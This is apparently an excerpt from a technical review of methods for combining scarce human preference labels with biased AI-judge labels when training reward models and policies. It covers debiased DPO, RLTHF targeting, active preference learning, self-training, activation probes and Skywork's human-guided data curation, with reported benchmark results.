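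$$L_{\text{DB-DPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI}} \ell_{\text{DPO}}(\hat z_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human}} w_i\big[\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\hat z_i) - \ell_{\text{DPO}}(z_i)\big].$$

The weight is necessary because human labels often come from an existing dataset, whose answers differ from those in the AI-labeled set. A judge that mishandles one kind of answer may do well on another. For a prompt x with answers y₁ and y₂, the weight is the density ratio

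$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(y_2 \mid x)},$$

where each π is the probability that the source of that set would produce the answer. If both answers are twice as likely to come from the source of the AI-labeled set, the pair counts four times.

These probabilities are usually unknown, so Xia and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two sources apart and derived the weights from its predictions. They limited the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25 before rescaling them. This keeps a few pairs from dominating, but lets the weights correct only small differences between the sources. On summaries, the estimated weights raised the win rate by about half a point over using no weights, which is within the margin of error.

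They tested three tasks, with target labels (the trusted labels that stand for human ones) on 20% of the training data. They built a different bias into the judge for each task:

- For positive film reviews, the judge chose the first answer when the two were close in sentiment.
- For summaries, it chose the longer one when the lengths differed by more than 4.5 words.
- For dialogue, it chose the answer it would have been clearly more likely to write itself.

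The judges agreed with the target labels 63–67% of the time. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat a comparison answer, which came from the model before preference training for film reviews and from the dataset for the other tasks.

| Task and evaluator | DPO on the plain mixture | DB-DPO | DPO on target labels only, for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
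| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

DB-DPO closed 29% to 55% of the gap between training on the plain mixture and training on a full set of target labels. On summaries, it beat the mixture at every share of target labels from 5% to 30%. The dialogue gains are less certain because each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

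No people labeled data for these experiments. A sentiment model supplied the target labels for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two tasks. Haiku also served as an evaluator, so the rows for GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in training, are the better check on whether the gains carry over to other evaluators. The researchers trained each policy only once, so the margins of error account for variation between test prompts but not between training runs. Built-in biases make it clear what the correction has to fix, but a real judge has many biases at once, some of which may be harder to detect.

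The comparison also lacks a policy trained on the 20% of target labels alone. This matters because the judges were weak. At 63–67% agreement with evenly split labels, the formula for averages gives a factor of only 1.07 to 1.13. DB-DPO handles biased labels better than plain pooling, but discarding the AI labels might have worked about as well.

The same researchers also developed debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), which does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model. The judge compares the policy's new answers with those of a reference model, which gives a direct estimate of how often people would prefer the policy's answers. DIPO then subtracts the judge's error, measured on the human-labeled pairs and reweighted. DIPO builds on an estimator from *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which approaches the right value if either the preference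 model or the reference policy is correct.

DIPO beat its uncorrected counterpart by 3.3 points on film reviews. On summaries, it did 4.3 points better with Haiku as the judge but slightly worse with GPT-6 Luna, at 67.0% against 67.7%. A variant called DIPO+ adds a term based on the target labels alone and scored much higher, for example 86.8% against DIPO's 73.5% on film reviews. But Xia and colleagues point out that the extra term also halves the effective penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

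### Why a reward model might beat the limit

The limit of Dorner and colleagues applies to unbiased estimates of a single average that ignore what the answers say. A reward model reads the answers, so it can learn where the judge goes wrong. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, use a model of this kind:

$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \sigma(X^\top\theta + W^\top a).$$

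X contains the differences between the two answers that matter to people, and θ is how much each one matters. W contains features that may sway the judge, and a is how strongly they do. Human labels follow the same formula without the second term.

If the judge's bias comes only from length and formatting, correcting it requires estimating only two numbers. A few thousand human labels are enough to estimate both well, and the reward model can then learn almost everything else from the AI labels nearly as well as if they were unbiased. This works only if the correction includes the right features. If the judge also favors a confident tone and the correction leaves tone out, the reward model will learn that preference as if it were people's own.

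A reward model can also tolerate some bias. To pick the best of several answers, it only needs to put them in the right order, and a small bias often leaves the order unchanged. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore accept some bias in return for less noise. They show that if each training step must be unbiased, its noise can't fall below a level that depends on the number of human labels. Adding AI labels doesn't lower that level unless the AI and human labels are perfectly correlated.

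Their method removes only a fraction a of the judge's bias B (this a is a single number, unrelated to the one in Du and colleagues' formula). With unlimited AI labels, the best fraction is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

where S is the variance of a human label that remains after accounting for the AI label. In the length example at 75% agreement, B is 0.08 and S is 0.187. With 5,000 relevant human labels, the best fraction is 0.99, so the developer should correct almost fully. If only 50 of the human-labeled pairs bear on the feature, it falls to 0.63. The typical error is then 4.9 points, compared with 6.1 for the best unbiased estimate.

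In practice nobody knows B, so ABC-Align estimates it during training. Frankel and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier corrections when trusted labels were scarce. Their largest preference test used GPT-4 labels from UltraFeedback, so it is not direct evidence about human labels.

The limit on estimating averages also does not account for the useful features that a network can learn from AI labels. The music reward model from Ma and colleagues probably learned such features.

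### What the correction needs

The most important requirement is that the developer draws the human-labeled pairs at random, or at least with known probabilities. Suppose the pool has 100,000 pairs, and people prefer the longer answer in 55% of them while the AI judge picks it in 63%. The judge's average bias is 8 points, but it is 28 points on the 20,000 hard pairs and only 3 points on the 80,000 easy ones. If people label only hard pairs, the correction subtracts 28 points from 63% and gives 35%, which is off by 20 points instead of the original 8.

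Unequal sampling is fine if the developer accounts for it. If people label 2,500 hard pairs and 2,500 easy pairs, a hard pair has a 1 in 8 chance of being chosen and an easy pair has a 1 in 32 chance. Weighting each pair by the inverse of its chance, 8 for hard pairs and 32 for easy ones, recovers the average bias of 8 points. Without the weights, the correction would subtract 15.5 points. Weighting can't fix the problem if some kinds of pairs have no chance of being chosen.

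The judge must also behave the same way on both sets, which requires keeping the model and the prompt the same. Mozer says that providers often update their models without notice, so a developer who labels the two sets months apart may be correcting for the bias of a different judge.

If the developer fine-tunes the judge on the same human labels that later measure its bias, the judge will do unusually well on those pairs, and the correction will be too small. The usual remedy is to split the human labels into parts and measure the error on each part with a judge trained on the others. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) develops a version of the correction for predictors trained on the small labeled set.

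A correction that is right on average can be wrong for every group. If the judge overrates length by 16 points in casual chat and not at all in mathematics, subtracting 8 points everywhere leaves it overrating length by 8 points in chat and underrating it by 8 in mathematics. Mozer shows that more labels do not fix this, and recommends a separate correction for each group. The corrected loss can make these separate corrections automatically if the reward model can tell the groups apart, but each correction then depends on that group's own human labels. With 50 human labels for a topic and a judge at 75% agreement, the full correction has a standard error of about 7 points, almost as large as the 8-point bias it is meant to remove.

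## Which comparisons should go to people?

People should mainly label the comparisons where the AI label is likely to be wrong and the mistake would matter, plus a random sample of the rest. Good targeting can find more than twice as many wrong AI labels as random selection for the same budget. But the most striking result, in which a dataset with 6–7% human labels matched a fully human-labeled one, relied on "human" labels that were much cleaner than real ones. Targeting also tends to miss mistakes that the judge model makes confidently and consistently.

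### Four ways to choose

The simplest rule is to choose pairs at random. This gives every pair an equal chance of being chosen, but it wastes human labels. If the judge model is wrong on a quarter of the pairs, three out of four human labels only confirm the AI label, and sending a random 6% of the pairs to people corrects 1.5% of the labels.

Another rule is to choose the pairs the reward model is most uncertain about, usually those whose two answers get nearly the same score. The scores can be close because the answers are about equally good, in which case people will disagree with each other and a wrong label does little harm. They can also be close because the reward model hasn't learned what matters for this kind of pair, in which case a human label is valuable. We can't tell from the gap alone which is the case.

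A developer can also look for evidence that a particular AI label is wrong. For example, the reward model may score the AI judge's choice lower than the other response, two AI judges may disagree, or the pair may resemble earlier ones where people overruled the judge.

Finally, a developer can choose which comparisons go to people by topic or stakes. Suppose a judge model mislabels 5% of medical comparisons and 30% of casual chat comparisons, but a medical mistake does 20 times as much harm. A human label on a medical comparison then prevents more than three times as much expected harm (0.05 × 20 = 1, against 0.3), although a rule based on uncertainty would favor the chat comparisons. The judge's scores don't measure harm, so someone has to estimate it separately.

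*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) assigns human labels to the pairs where they should most improve a combined measure of welfare across different groups of users, and uses AI labels for the rest. The paper also describes an earlier method, hybrid preference routing, which considers the possible ways to split the pairs between people and AI, predicts how good the resulting reward model would be for each, and picks the best split. Tests of that earlier method covered reward models and best-of-N, but not policies trained with reinforcement learning or DPO.

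### RLTHF step by step

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed the best-known method for finding likely AI errors. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method works as follows:

1. A judge model, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair, the developer subtracts the score of the answer the judge rejected from the score of the answer it chose, and ranks the pairs by this gap.
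4. At the very bottom of the ranking, where the reward model strongly contradicts the judge, the developer reverses the labels automatically.
5. People label pairs from just above that region.
6. The next training set contains the human labels, each repeated four times, and the AI labels with the largest gaps. The developer leaves out the doubtful AI labels in between.
7. The developer trains a new reward model on this set and returns to step 3.

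The method finds the boundaries from the shape of the ranking. If the gaps at the top drop sharply to about 3 and then level off, the method treats labels above 3 as reliable. It automatically reverses labels below −3, and people start labeling from that point. Later rounds restore more of the doubtful AI labels because the reward model has improved.

The ranking can expose mistakes because a reward model learns general patterns. If a judge usually prefers accurate answers but picks the less accurate one in one pair, the reward model will tend to score the accurate answer higher, which makes the gap for that pair negative.

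Xu and colleagues tested the method on 161,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and 93,000 pairs of summaries from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts. On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when 6% of the labels came from people. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% human labels. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy by only about 1 point on HH-RLHF and less than 2 on TL;DR.

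Starting with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini put results 2.6 and 5.6 points behind on the two datasets, but the difference had almost disappeared once 10% of the labels were human.

### How much did the targeting contribute?

The researchers switched off some parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These runs started from GPT-4o mini's labels and lasted five rounds. By the end, people had labeled 5% of the full dataset.

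| Version | HH-RLHF accuracy | TL;DR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, without repeating them or dropping AI labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The targeted human labels barely helped unless the developer also repeated them and dropped the doubtful AI labels. This fits the earlier finding that a small human set has little effect in an unweighted pool. Repeating each human label eight times was worse than repeating it four times, probably because the reward model then fitted the human set too closely. Collecting the human labels in rounds was up to 4.2 points better than collecting them all at once.

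The comparison with random selection is hard to interpret. The random baseline seems to have mixed its human labels into the AI labels without repeating or dropping any. A fairer baseline would choose pairs at random and then treat the labels exactly as RLTHF does. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the 15-point gain came from choosing the right pairs.

### Where the "human" labels came from

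The 6% is a share of the whole dataset, but the method ran on a random quarter of it, about 40,000 pairs, and used human labels for about 24% of those, or 9,700. On TL;DR the share was about 28%. The final reward model then labeled the full dataset. The 6% figure is reasonable for estimating cost, but the reward model learned from data with a much higher share of human labels.

When the method selected a comparison for human labeling, the researchers looked up the label in the existing dataset instead of collecting a new one. This is a normal way to simulate annotation, but they had already changed some of the labels. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that didn't match this model's prediction, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth for all experiments, apparently including the test.

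This explains the unusually high accuracy. Two annotators of HH-RLHF agree only about 63% of the time, according to figures cited in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026). A reward model can't predict individual choices this inconsistent 90% of the time, but it can predict another reward model's verdicts that accurately.

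Because of the changed labels, the 6% also understates how much human data the method relied on. After the reversals, every label agreed with a reward model trained on all 161,000 human labels, so each of the 9,700 labels the method used as human labels carried information from the whole human-labeled dataset. A developer with only 9,700 real human labels would not have that information.

Xu and colleagues say they reversed the labels because people often make mistakes on the same difficult pairs that the method sends to them, and repeating those labels spreads the mistakes. They consider this an unfair penalty from using old public datasets, and expect annotators with less work to make fewer errors. They may be partly right, but even careful people disagree on difficult pairs. Asking three people about each pair and taking the majority would make the labels cleaner but triple the cost, from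 6% to 18%.

The policies trained on these labels are somewhat better evidence, because their evaluation did not depend on the changed labels. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the same model before DPO. The table shows how often Claude preferred the trained model's answers.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
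|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF beat even the full set of human labels. With 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the leads of 2.4 and 2.1 points over the cleaned human labels could partly be chance. The lead over the original labels on HH-RLHF is much larger. But the judge was a language model, which may rate policies trained on consistent labels higher for reasons that people don't share. The researchers sensibly chose Claude because GPT models might favor labels that originally came from GPT-4o, but that choice doesn't show what people would prefer.

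### Choosing informative pairs

Active preference learning, a larger field, is the study of which pairs to label when there are no AI labels. The theoretical case for labeling close pairs is strong. A label on an evenly matched pair has a Fisher information of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a pair where 90% of people agree. Labels on close pairs therefore give the model the most information about how much each feature of an answer matters, even when it is unimportant which answer in the pair wins.

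Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine closeness with uncertainty about the gap itself. For each pair, their method estimates the gap in scores, $\hat\Delta$, and a margin of error, D. It asks people about the pair with the largest value of

$$D - |\hat\Delta|.$$

Suppose the estimated gap is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.6 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range favors the same answer, and the formula gives that pair a score of −0.5. The second pair scores 0.5, so it goes to people.

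In a simple theoretical case with d separate features, one of which has a small effect ε, a method that uses only the margin of error needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the new method needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and an effect of 0.1, the first method needs 10,000 labels and the new one needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The practical gains are smaller. On HH-RLHF, Zhao and Jun trained only a scoring head on a frozen language model, added labels in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their method was consistently more accurate than random selection and four other rules. It was also better at picking the best of eight answers, although some of the differences could be due to chance. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also found that adaptive pairing beat random pairing when labels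 were scarce. Their best method used the format of a Swiss chess tournament and paired answers by how informative the comparison was likely to be.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection gave no consistent improvement over random selection and took about 20 times as long per round. The policies had up to 7 billion parameters and were trained with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new answers to compare. One suggested explanation is that the policy's own answers are already varied and relevant, so it can learn enough from a random sample.

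That study tested only one rule, which chose prompts where the policy's output was uncertain and then pairs with a large gap in estimated reward, nearly the opposite of choosing close pairs. AI judges supplied all the labels, so the extra computing time was expensive relative to the labels. If human labels cost a dollar or more each, the extra computing time might be worth paying for. Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, avoid the collapse in general ability that occurred in some runs with random selection.

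Noisy human labels may be a bigger obstacle. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested selection rules on simulated control tasks. With perfect artificial labels, its active method matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks. With labels from crowd workers, no method learned the preferences well, and none of the active versions beat its random counterpart. Control tasks are very different from judging text, but the result, like RLTHF's use of cleaned labels, raises doubt about whether active selection helps when human labels are noisy.

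### Making a few labels go further

A developer can use a few human labels to label many other pairs automatically, instead of choosing pairs more carefully. Self-training is an early version of this for reward models. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a small labeled set and had it label the remaining pairs. They kept only the labels it was at least 80% sure of, trained on them together with the original set, and repeated the process.

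An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 43,750 labels, one sixteenth of the dataset, scored 68.8% on RewardBench. Three rounds of self-training raised its score to 84.2%, close to the 86.2% reached with all the labels. A smaller model first trained on a quarter of the labels improved from 52.4% to 62.5%, compared with 65.8% with all the labels. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because each round continued from the previous model. The original labels came from a mixture of human and AI sources.

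Self-training barely improved accuracy on HH-RLHF in the RLTHF test without human labels, raising it from 75.0% to 75.7%. The starting labels may explain the difference. Self-training can correct scattered mistakes, but it can't detect consistent errors in the original labels. In the formatting example, a reward model with a bonus of 2.2 assigns a 90% probability to the formatted answer being better, so its biased labels would pass the 80% threshold.

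Galatolo and Beloucif train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. The probe learns from 500 human-labeled pairs in under a minute and then labels 50,000 more. On HH-RLHF, it matched the human labels 57–62% of the time, close to the 63% at which annotators agree with each other. Language models of up to 14 billion parameters did no better than chance when asked to judge the same pairs.

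With DPO, training on the 50,000 probe labels beat training on the 500 human labels for four of five models. For the largest model, the policy trained on probe labels won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%. The advantage disappeared once the other policy was trained on 1,000 to 2,500 human labels. The formula for random errors predicts nearly the same range. At 57–62% agreement, each probe label is worth 0.02 to 0.06 of a human label, so 50,000 are worth about 1,000 to 2,900. The close match may be partly luck, since a probe's errors are unlikely to be random.

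The largest model with probe labels lost about two thirds of its comparisons against a policy trained on 50,000 human labels. Identity preference optimization, which tolerates wrong labels better than DPO, often did much better. A language model judged most of these comparisons, but four people who rated 250 pairs of answers found the same pattern.

Probes may be most useful for groups whose preferences differ from the mainstream. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with diverse backgrounds, Galatolo and Beloucif could separate preferred from rejected answers in the activations of a model that had only been pretrained. The separation was much weaker or absent in the chatbot version. If that holds generally, a developer should build the probe on the pretrained version.

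### The confident mistakes that selection misses

The formatting example shows why ranking pairs by the reward model's scores can fail. Take 100 pairs that differ only in formatting. The judge model chooses the formatted answer in 90 of them, while people would choose it 57% of the time. The reward model has learned a formatting bonus of 2.2, so the 90 labels for the formatted answer get a gap of +2.2 and look reliable, while the 10 for the plain answer get −2.2 and look like mistakes.

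People therefore see only the pairs where the judge did not follow its bias. Suppose they label those 10 pairs and the developer counts each human label four times. If the people's choices are unrelated to the judge's, the reward model's predicted preference for formatting falls only from 90% to 87%. Labeling 10 random pairs instead would have lowered it to 80%. If the gaps were large enough for automatic reversal, the predicted preference would rise to 100%. Another round wouldn't help, because the 90 biased labels would still be at the top of the ranking.

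To check for this, RLTHF has people label a random sample from the top of the ranking, less than 0.1% of the pairs, before the first round. For 40,000 pairs that is fewer than 40 labels, which is enough to notice that the judge misunderstood the task but too few to detect a moderate bias.

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a method for training language models on reasoning problems, uses part of the labeling budget on problems where the model is confident. The model answers each problem eight times, and its most common answer becomes the preferred one. Some of the budget goes to problems where the eight answers vary most. The rest goes to problems where the answers agree but the problem looks unusual, meaning that the model's activations are far from those for problems it is known to have solved.

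In the fourth round, 83–87% of the labels selected for being unusual were wrong, even though the model had been consistent. Choosing the least consistent problems from the same group found errors 70–74% of the time, and random selection found far fewer. These rates are high because the model, Llama 3 8B, was weak at the tasks. GPT-5, which could see the correct answers, replaced human labelers. Preferences have no answer key, so it's unclear how well the approach would find a confident bias toward formatting.

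Better selection was only one reason that *CoAct* performed well. With only the purchased labels, the model solved 36.4% of grade-school math problems. Adding its own labels and newly generated problems raised this to 43.6%, compared with 39.4% for the best competing selection rule.

A system at the online furniture retailer Wayfair gives a more realistic picture of how many errors get through. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which checks whether product photos follow 11 rules. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one with reasoning and one without, can make the decision. A small router predicts whether each version will be right and sends the photo to people if both seem likely to fail.

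The router sent 305 of 1,405 test photos to people. Both versions were wrong on 51% of those photos and on about 12.6% of the 1,100 that stayed with the AI. The router therefore caught 155 of the 294 joint failures, or 53%. Choosing the same number of photos at random would have caught about 22%. Using the models' reported confidence instead worked nearly as well as the router, with a final accuracy of 82.0% against 82.8%, and needed slightly fewer human reviews.

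The joint failures occurred on all five subjective rules, such as whether the product is the main focus of the photo, and on none of the six objective ones, such as whether the photo contains text. This supports selection by topic, since a developer could have sent people the subjective questions without knowing anything about individual photos. These were product photos rather than preference pairs, but the AI judges discussed earlier also had the most trouble with matters of taste.

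### Why some of the sample should be random

Targeting the human labels makes it hard to measure how good the AI labels are. The statistical correction in the previous section works only if every kind of pair has some chance of getting a human label, and RLTHF gives most of the top-ranked pairs no chance.

Choosing a modest share of the comparisons at random solves the problem at little cost. Suppose a selection rule works about as well as Wayfair's router. In a pool of 100,000 pairs, it flags 20,000. Half of those have wrong AI labels, as do 12.5% of the other 80,000, so the overall error rate is 20%. The developer can afford 5,000 human labels.

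| How the 5,000 human labels are spent | Wrong AI labels corrected | Standard error of the estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 1,000 | 0.57 points |
| 4,000 flagged pairs, 1,000 random | 2,200 | 0.95 points |
| All flagged pairs | 2,500 | No valid estimate |

Reserving a fifth of the budget for random pairs means 300 fewer corrections, but it gives the developer a usable estimate of the judge's error rate and about 800 labels on pairs that the selection rule would have skipped. Those labels offer the best chance of discovering a confident bias. If people keep choosing the plain answer where the judge chose the formatted one, the developer can start sending formatted pairs to people regardless of the reward model's scores.

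The labels for testing the final reward model should also come from random pairs, and the developer should keep them out of training. Adaptive selection can also undermine the guarantees for the reward model. Zhao and Jun point out that their confidence bounds do not hold for labels whose selection depended on earlier answers. In the version of their method with a full guarantee, people therefore label the chosen pairs a second time, and the final reward model is trained only on these new labels.

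## Can human labels guide the AI annotator instead?

Human labels can guide the AI annotator. Skywork AI used fewer than 500,000 human-verified comparisons as examples and filters for AI labels on 40 million noisy public comparisons, then trained the strongest open reward models of mid-2025 on the result. Used this way, human labels mainly improve the AI labels, and the final reward model need not train on the human ones. The main danger is that a mistake in the guidance spreads to every label the annotator makes.

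### How Skywork cleaned 40 million comparisons

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from comparisons in more than 40 public datasets. Each comparison already had a label, but many labels were wrong.

In the first stage, the team worked through about 1 million comparisons in eight rounds. Language models wrote notes on each one: the type of task, whether one answer is objectively better, how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. People used these notes to verify some of the pairs, and corrected the notes as they went. Each round then had four steps:

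1. Train a reward model on the AI-labeled pairs and test it on the human-verified ones.
2. Search the unverified pool for pairs that resemble the ones the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. A wrong prediction brings in eight similar pairs. A correct one brings in three if the model gave the right answer a probability of 70%, and one if it gave 90%.
3. For each new pair, find up to eight similar human-verified pairs and put them in the judge models' prompt as examples.
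4. Ask several judge models for repeated verdicts, with the answers in random order, and combine the verdicts.

RLTHF sends likely mistakes to people. Here most of them go to judge models, which see how people decided similar cases.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involved no new human labels. The team filtered the pairs with two reward models, the best model from the first stage and a gold reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. The judge models relabeled a pair only when the best model disagreed with its existing label, again with human examples in the prompt. The team kept a label only if the gold reward model and either the judges or the best model agreed with it. About 5 million pairs passed this check without any new notes or labels.

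The team trained seven reward models on the remaining 26 million pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The best of these, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. An eighth, experimental model was also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed, and averaged 88.6%. Such benchmarks have weaknesses, but the 85.8% model also produced better policies. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of one version of Llama 3.1 8B on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9 with the new reward model, and to 34.4 with the better of two older ones.

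### How many pairs did people verify?

The paper does not give an exact number of human labels but puts the total at fewer than 500,000, which would be under 2% of the 26 million pairs. It also reports that the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, which comes to only 80,000 to 120,000, or about 0.4% of the pairs.

It is also not entirely clear whether the human labels served only as guidance. Liu and colleagues describe the human-verified pairs as validation data, but they trained on these pairs together with the AI-labeled ones when measuring how the dataset improved from round to round. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training directly on human labels.

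### What did the human labels add?

Liu and colleagues ran several versions of the first round to find out which parts mattered, and compared the resulting reward models' average benchmark scores. Having judge models clean the data without human help added 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. Adding retrieved human examples to the judges' prompt gave 0.9 points more than plain AI labeling. Having people check the data added 2.3 points over the starting model.

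Human examples therefore gave less than half the gain of direct human checking, but they take much less human work because one verified pair can serve as an example for thousands of AI labels. Direct checking requires a person to look at every pair.

A second test, also limited to the first round, compared three ways for people to work. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of pairs:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model (71.0) |
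|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The AI-written notes as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided annotators may be noise. The gain from the full protocol is too large to be noise. That protocol required annotators to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run code to see whether it worked. They could also ask leading chatbots for help but had to make the final decision themselves, so the "human" labels that worked so well came from people and AI together.

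One round is a short test, but the team considered it infeasible to run every variant through all eight rounds. They did so for a version without human guidance. Its final reward model scored 74.2, compared with 79.0 for the version with human labels and 72.2 for the original, uncleaned data. Over eight rounds, AI-only cleaning therefore added about 2 points, and human guidance added nearly 5 more.

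Human labels made a larger difference when the team also reversed the labels that the process had rejected and added those pairs back. This raised the score from 79.0 to 83.0 with human labels, but only from 74.2 to 74.5 without them. Reversing a label helps only if it was wrong, and a separate check on samples from the second stage suggests why the human labels mattered. People agreed with 60% of the reversals when two older reward models served as the filter, and with 92% when the best and gold reward models did.

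In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model. One would expect this if many of the errors in public labels are systematic.

### How well did the guided labels match people's?

Liu and colleagues also relabeled the human-verified pairs in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the original human ones. They split the pairs into objective ones, whose labels are uncontroversial, and subjective ones, where people might reasonably disagree.

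| Who labeled the pairs | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |

If the errors were random, the rise from 63% to 84% would increase the value of each AI label on a subjective pair from 0.07 to 0.46 of a reference label. On objective pairs, the value would rise from 0.25 to 0.74.

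The table is good evidence that examples help a judge follow a protocol, but weaker evidence that the protocol matches what users want. It doesn't show that guided AI understands people better than people do. The original labels came from annotators who followed written guidelines and could use AI tools, so annotators without those tools were at a disadvantage. The retrieved examples came from the same collection of human-verified pairs, so a judge that sees eight of them can pick up the habits of a team of fewer than 20 annotators, including habits that most users don't share.

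A test on separate human-labeled pairs is more reassuring. The 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the models that helped label the data.

The team also combined all its judge models into one panel and tested it on the seven benchmarks. The panel averaged 86.0%, almost the same as the best reward model trained on only the 26 million pairs. The panel was better at recognizing correct answers (89.6% against 83.4% on one test), while the reward model was slightly better at predicting votes from Chatbot Arena (77.3% against 75.7%). Human guidance seems to have helped more with predicting which answers people prefer than with recognizing correct ones, which fits the strengths of judge models described earlier.

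### Training the judge on human labels

A developer can also train the judge model on the human labels, so that it no longer needs examples in its prompt. In an early version of this, *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to make the judge's reasoning more likely when it led to the labeled verdict and less likely when it led to the other one.

On new pairs from the training dataset, the trained judge was right 73.9% of the time, about the same as a Bradley–Terry reward model. The judge did better than that model on unfamiliar material. After training on a dataset of mathematics, code and logic, the Bradley–Terry model scored about 94% on similar pairs but worse than chance on the reasoning questions in RewardBench. The judge scored 90.2% on the similar pairs and 87.2% on the reasoning questions. However, GPT-4 labelled the general chat pairs, and the second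 dataset didn't consist of human preferences. The results therefore support training judges on labels, but not specifically on human labels.

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of model using human labels, training a judge and a Bradley–Terry model on all of HelpSteer3-Preference. The judge scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, while the Bradley–Terry model scored 78.5% and 68.9%. The gap was smaller between the best model of each kind, at 84.2% against 82.4% on RM-Bench and 75.1% against 73.7% on JudgeBench. The comparison is also not quite fair, because the judge started from a model that NVIDIA had already trained to reason. The researchers tried to train a judge from the Bradley–Terry model's starting point, but it didn't work.

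The judge needed more than 100 times as much computing for each verdict. This is a serious problem in reinforcement learning, where every new answer needs a score, but a much smaller one when labeling a fixed dataset. One sensible approach is to train a slow judge on the human labels, have it label the large set once, and train a fast reward model on those labels.

A very small set of human labels might be enough to guide an AI annotator, but the evidence is thin. In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) trained a judge on 3,000 pairs from an older Skywork dataset that mixes human and AI labels. It scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 61.2% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same number of pairs. But that Bradley–Terry model scored only 46.7% and 44.2% on two other tests, where guessing would give about 50%, so something was probably wrong with the baseline.

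### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Developers now usually train judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that matches the label, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026). Some also add pairs that a program can check. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, combines such pairs with human-labeled ones to train a judge that can run code.

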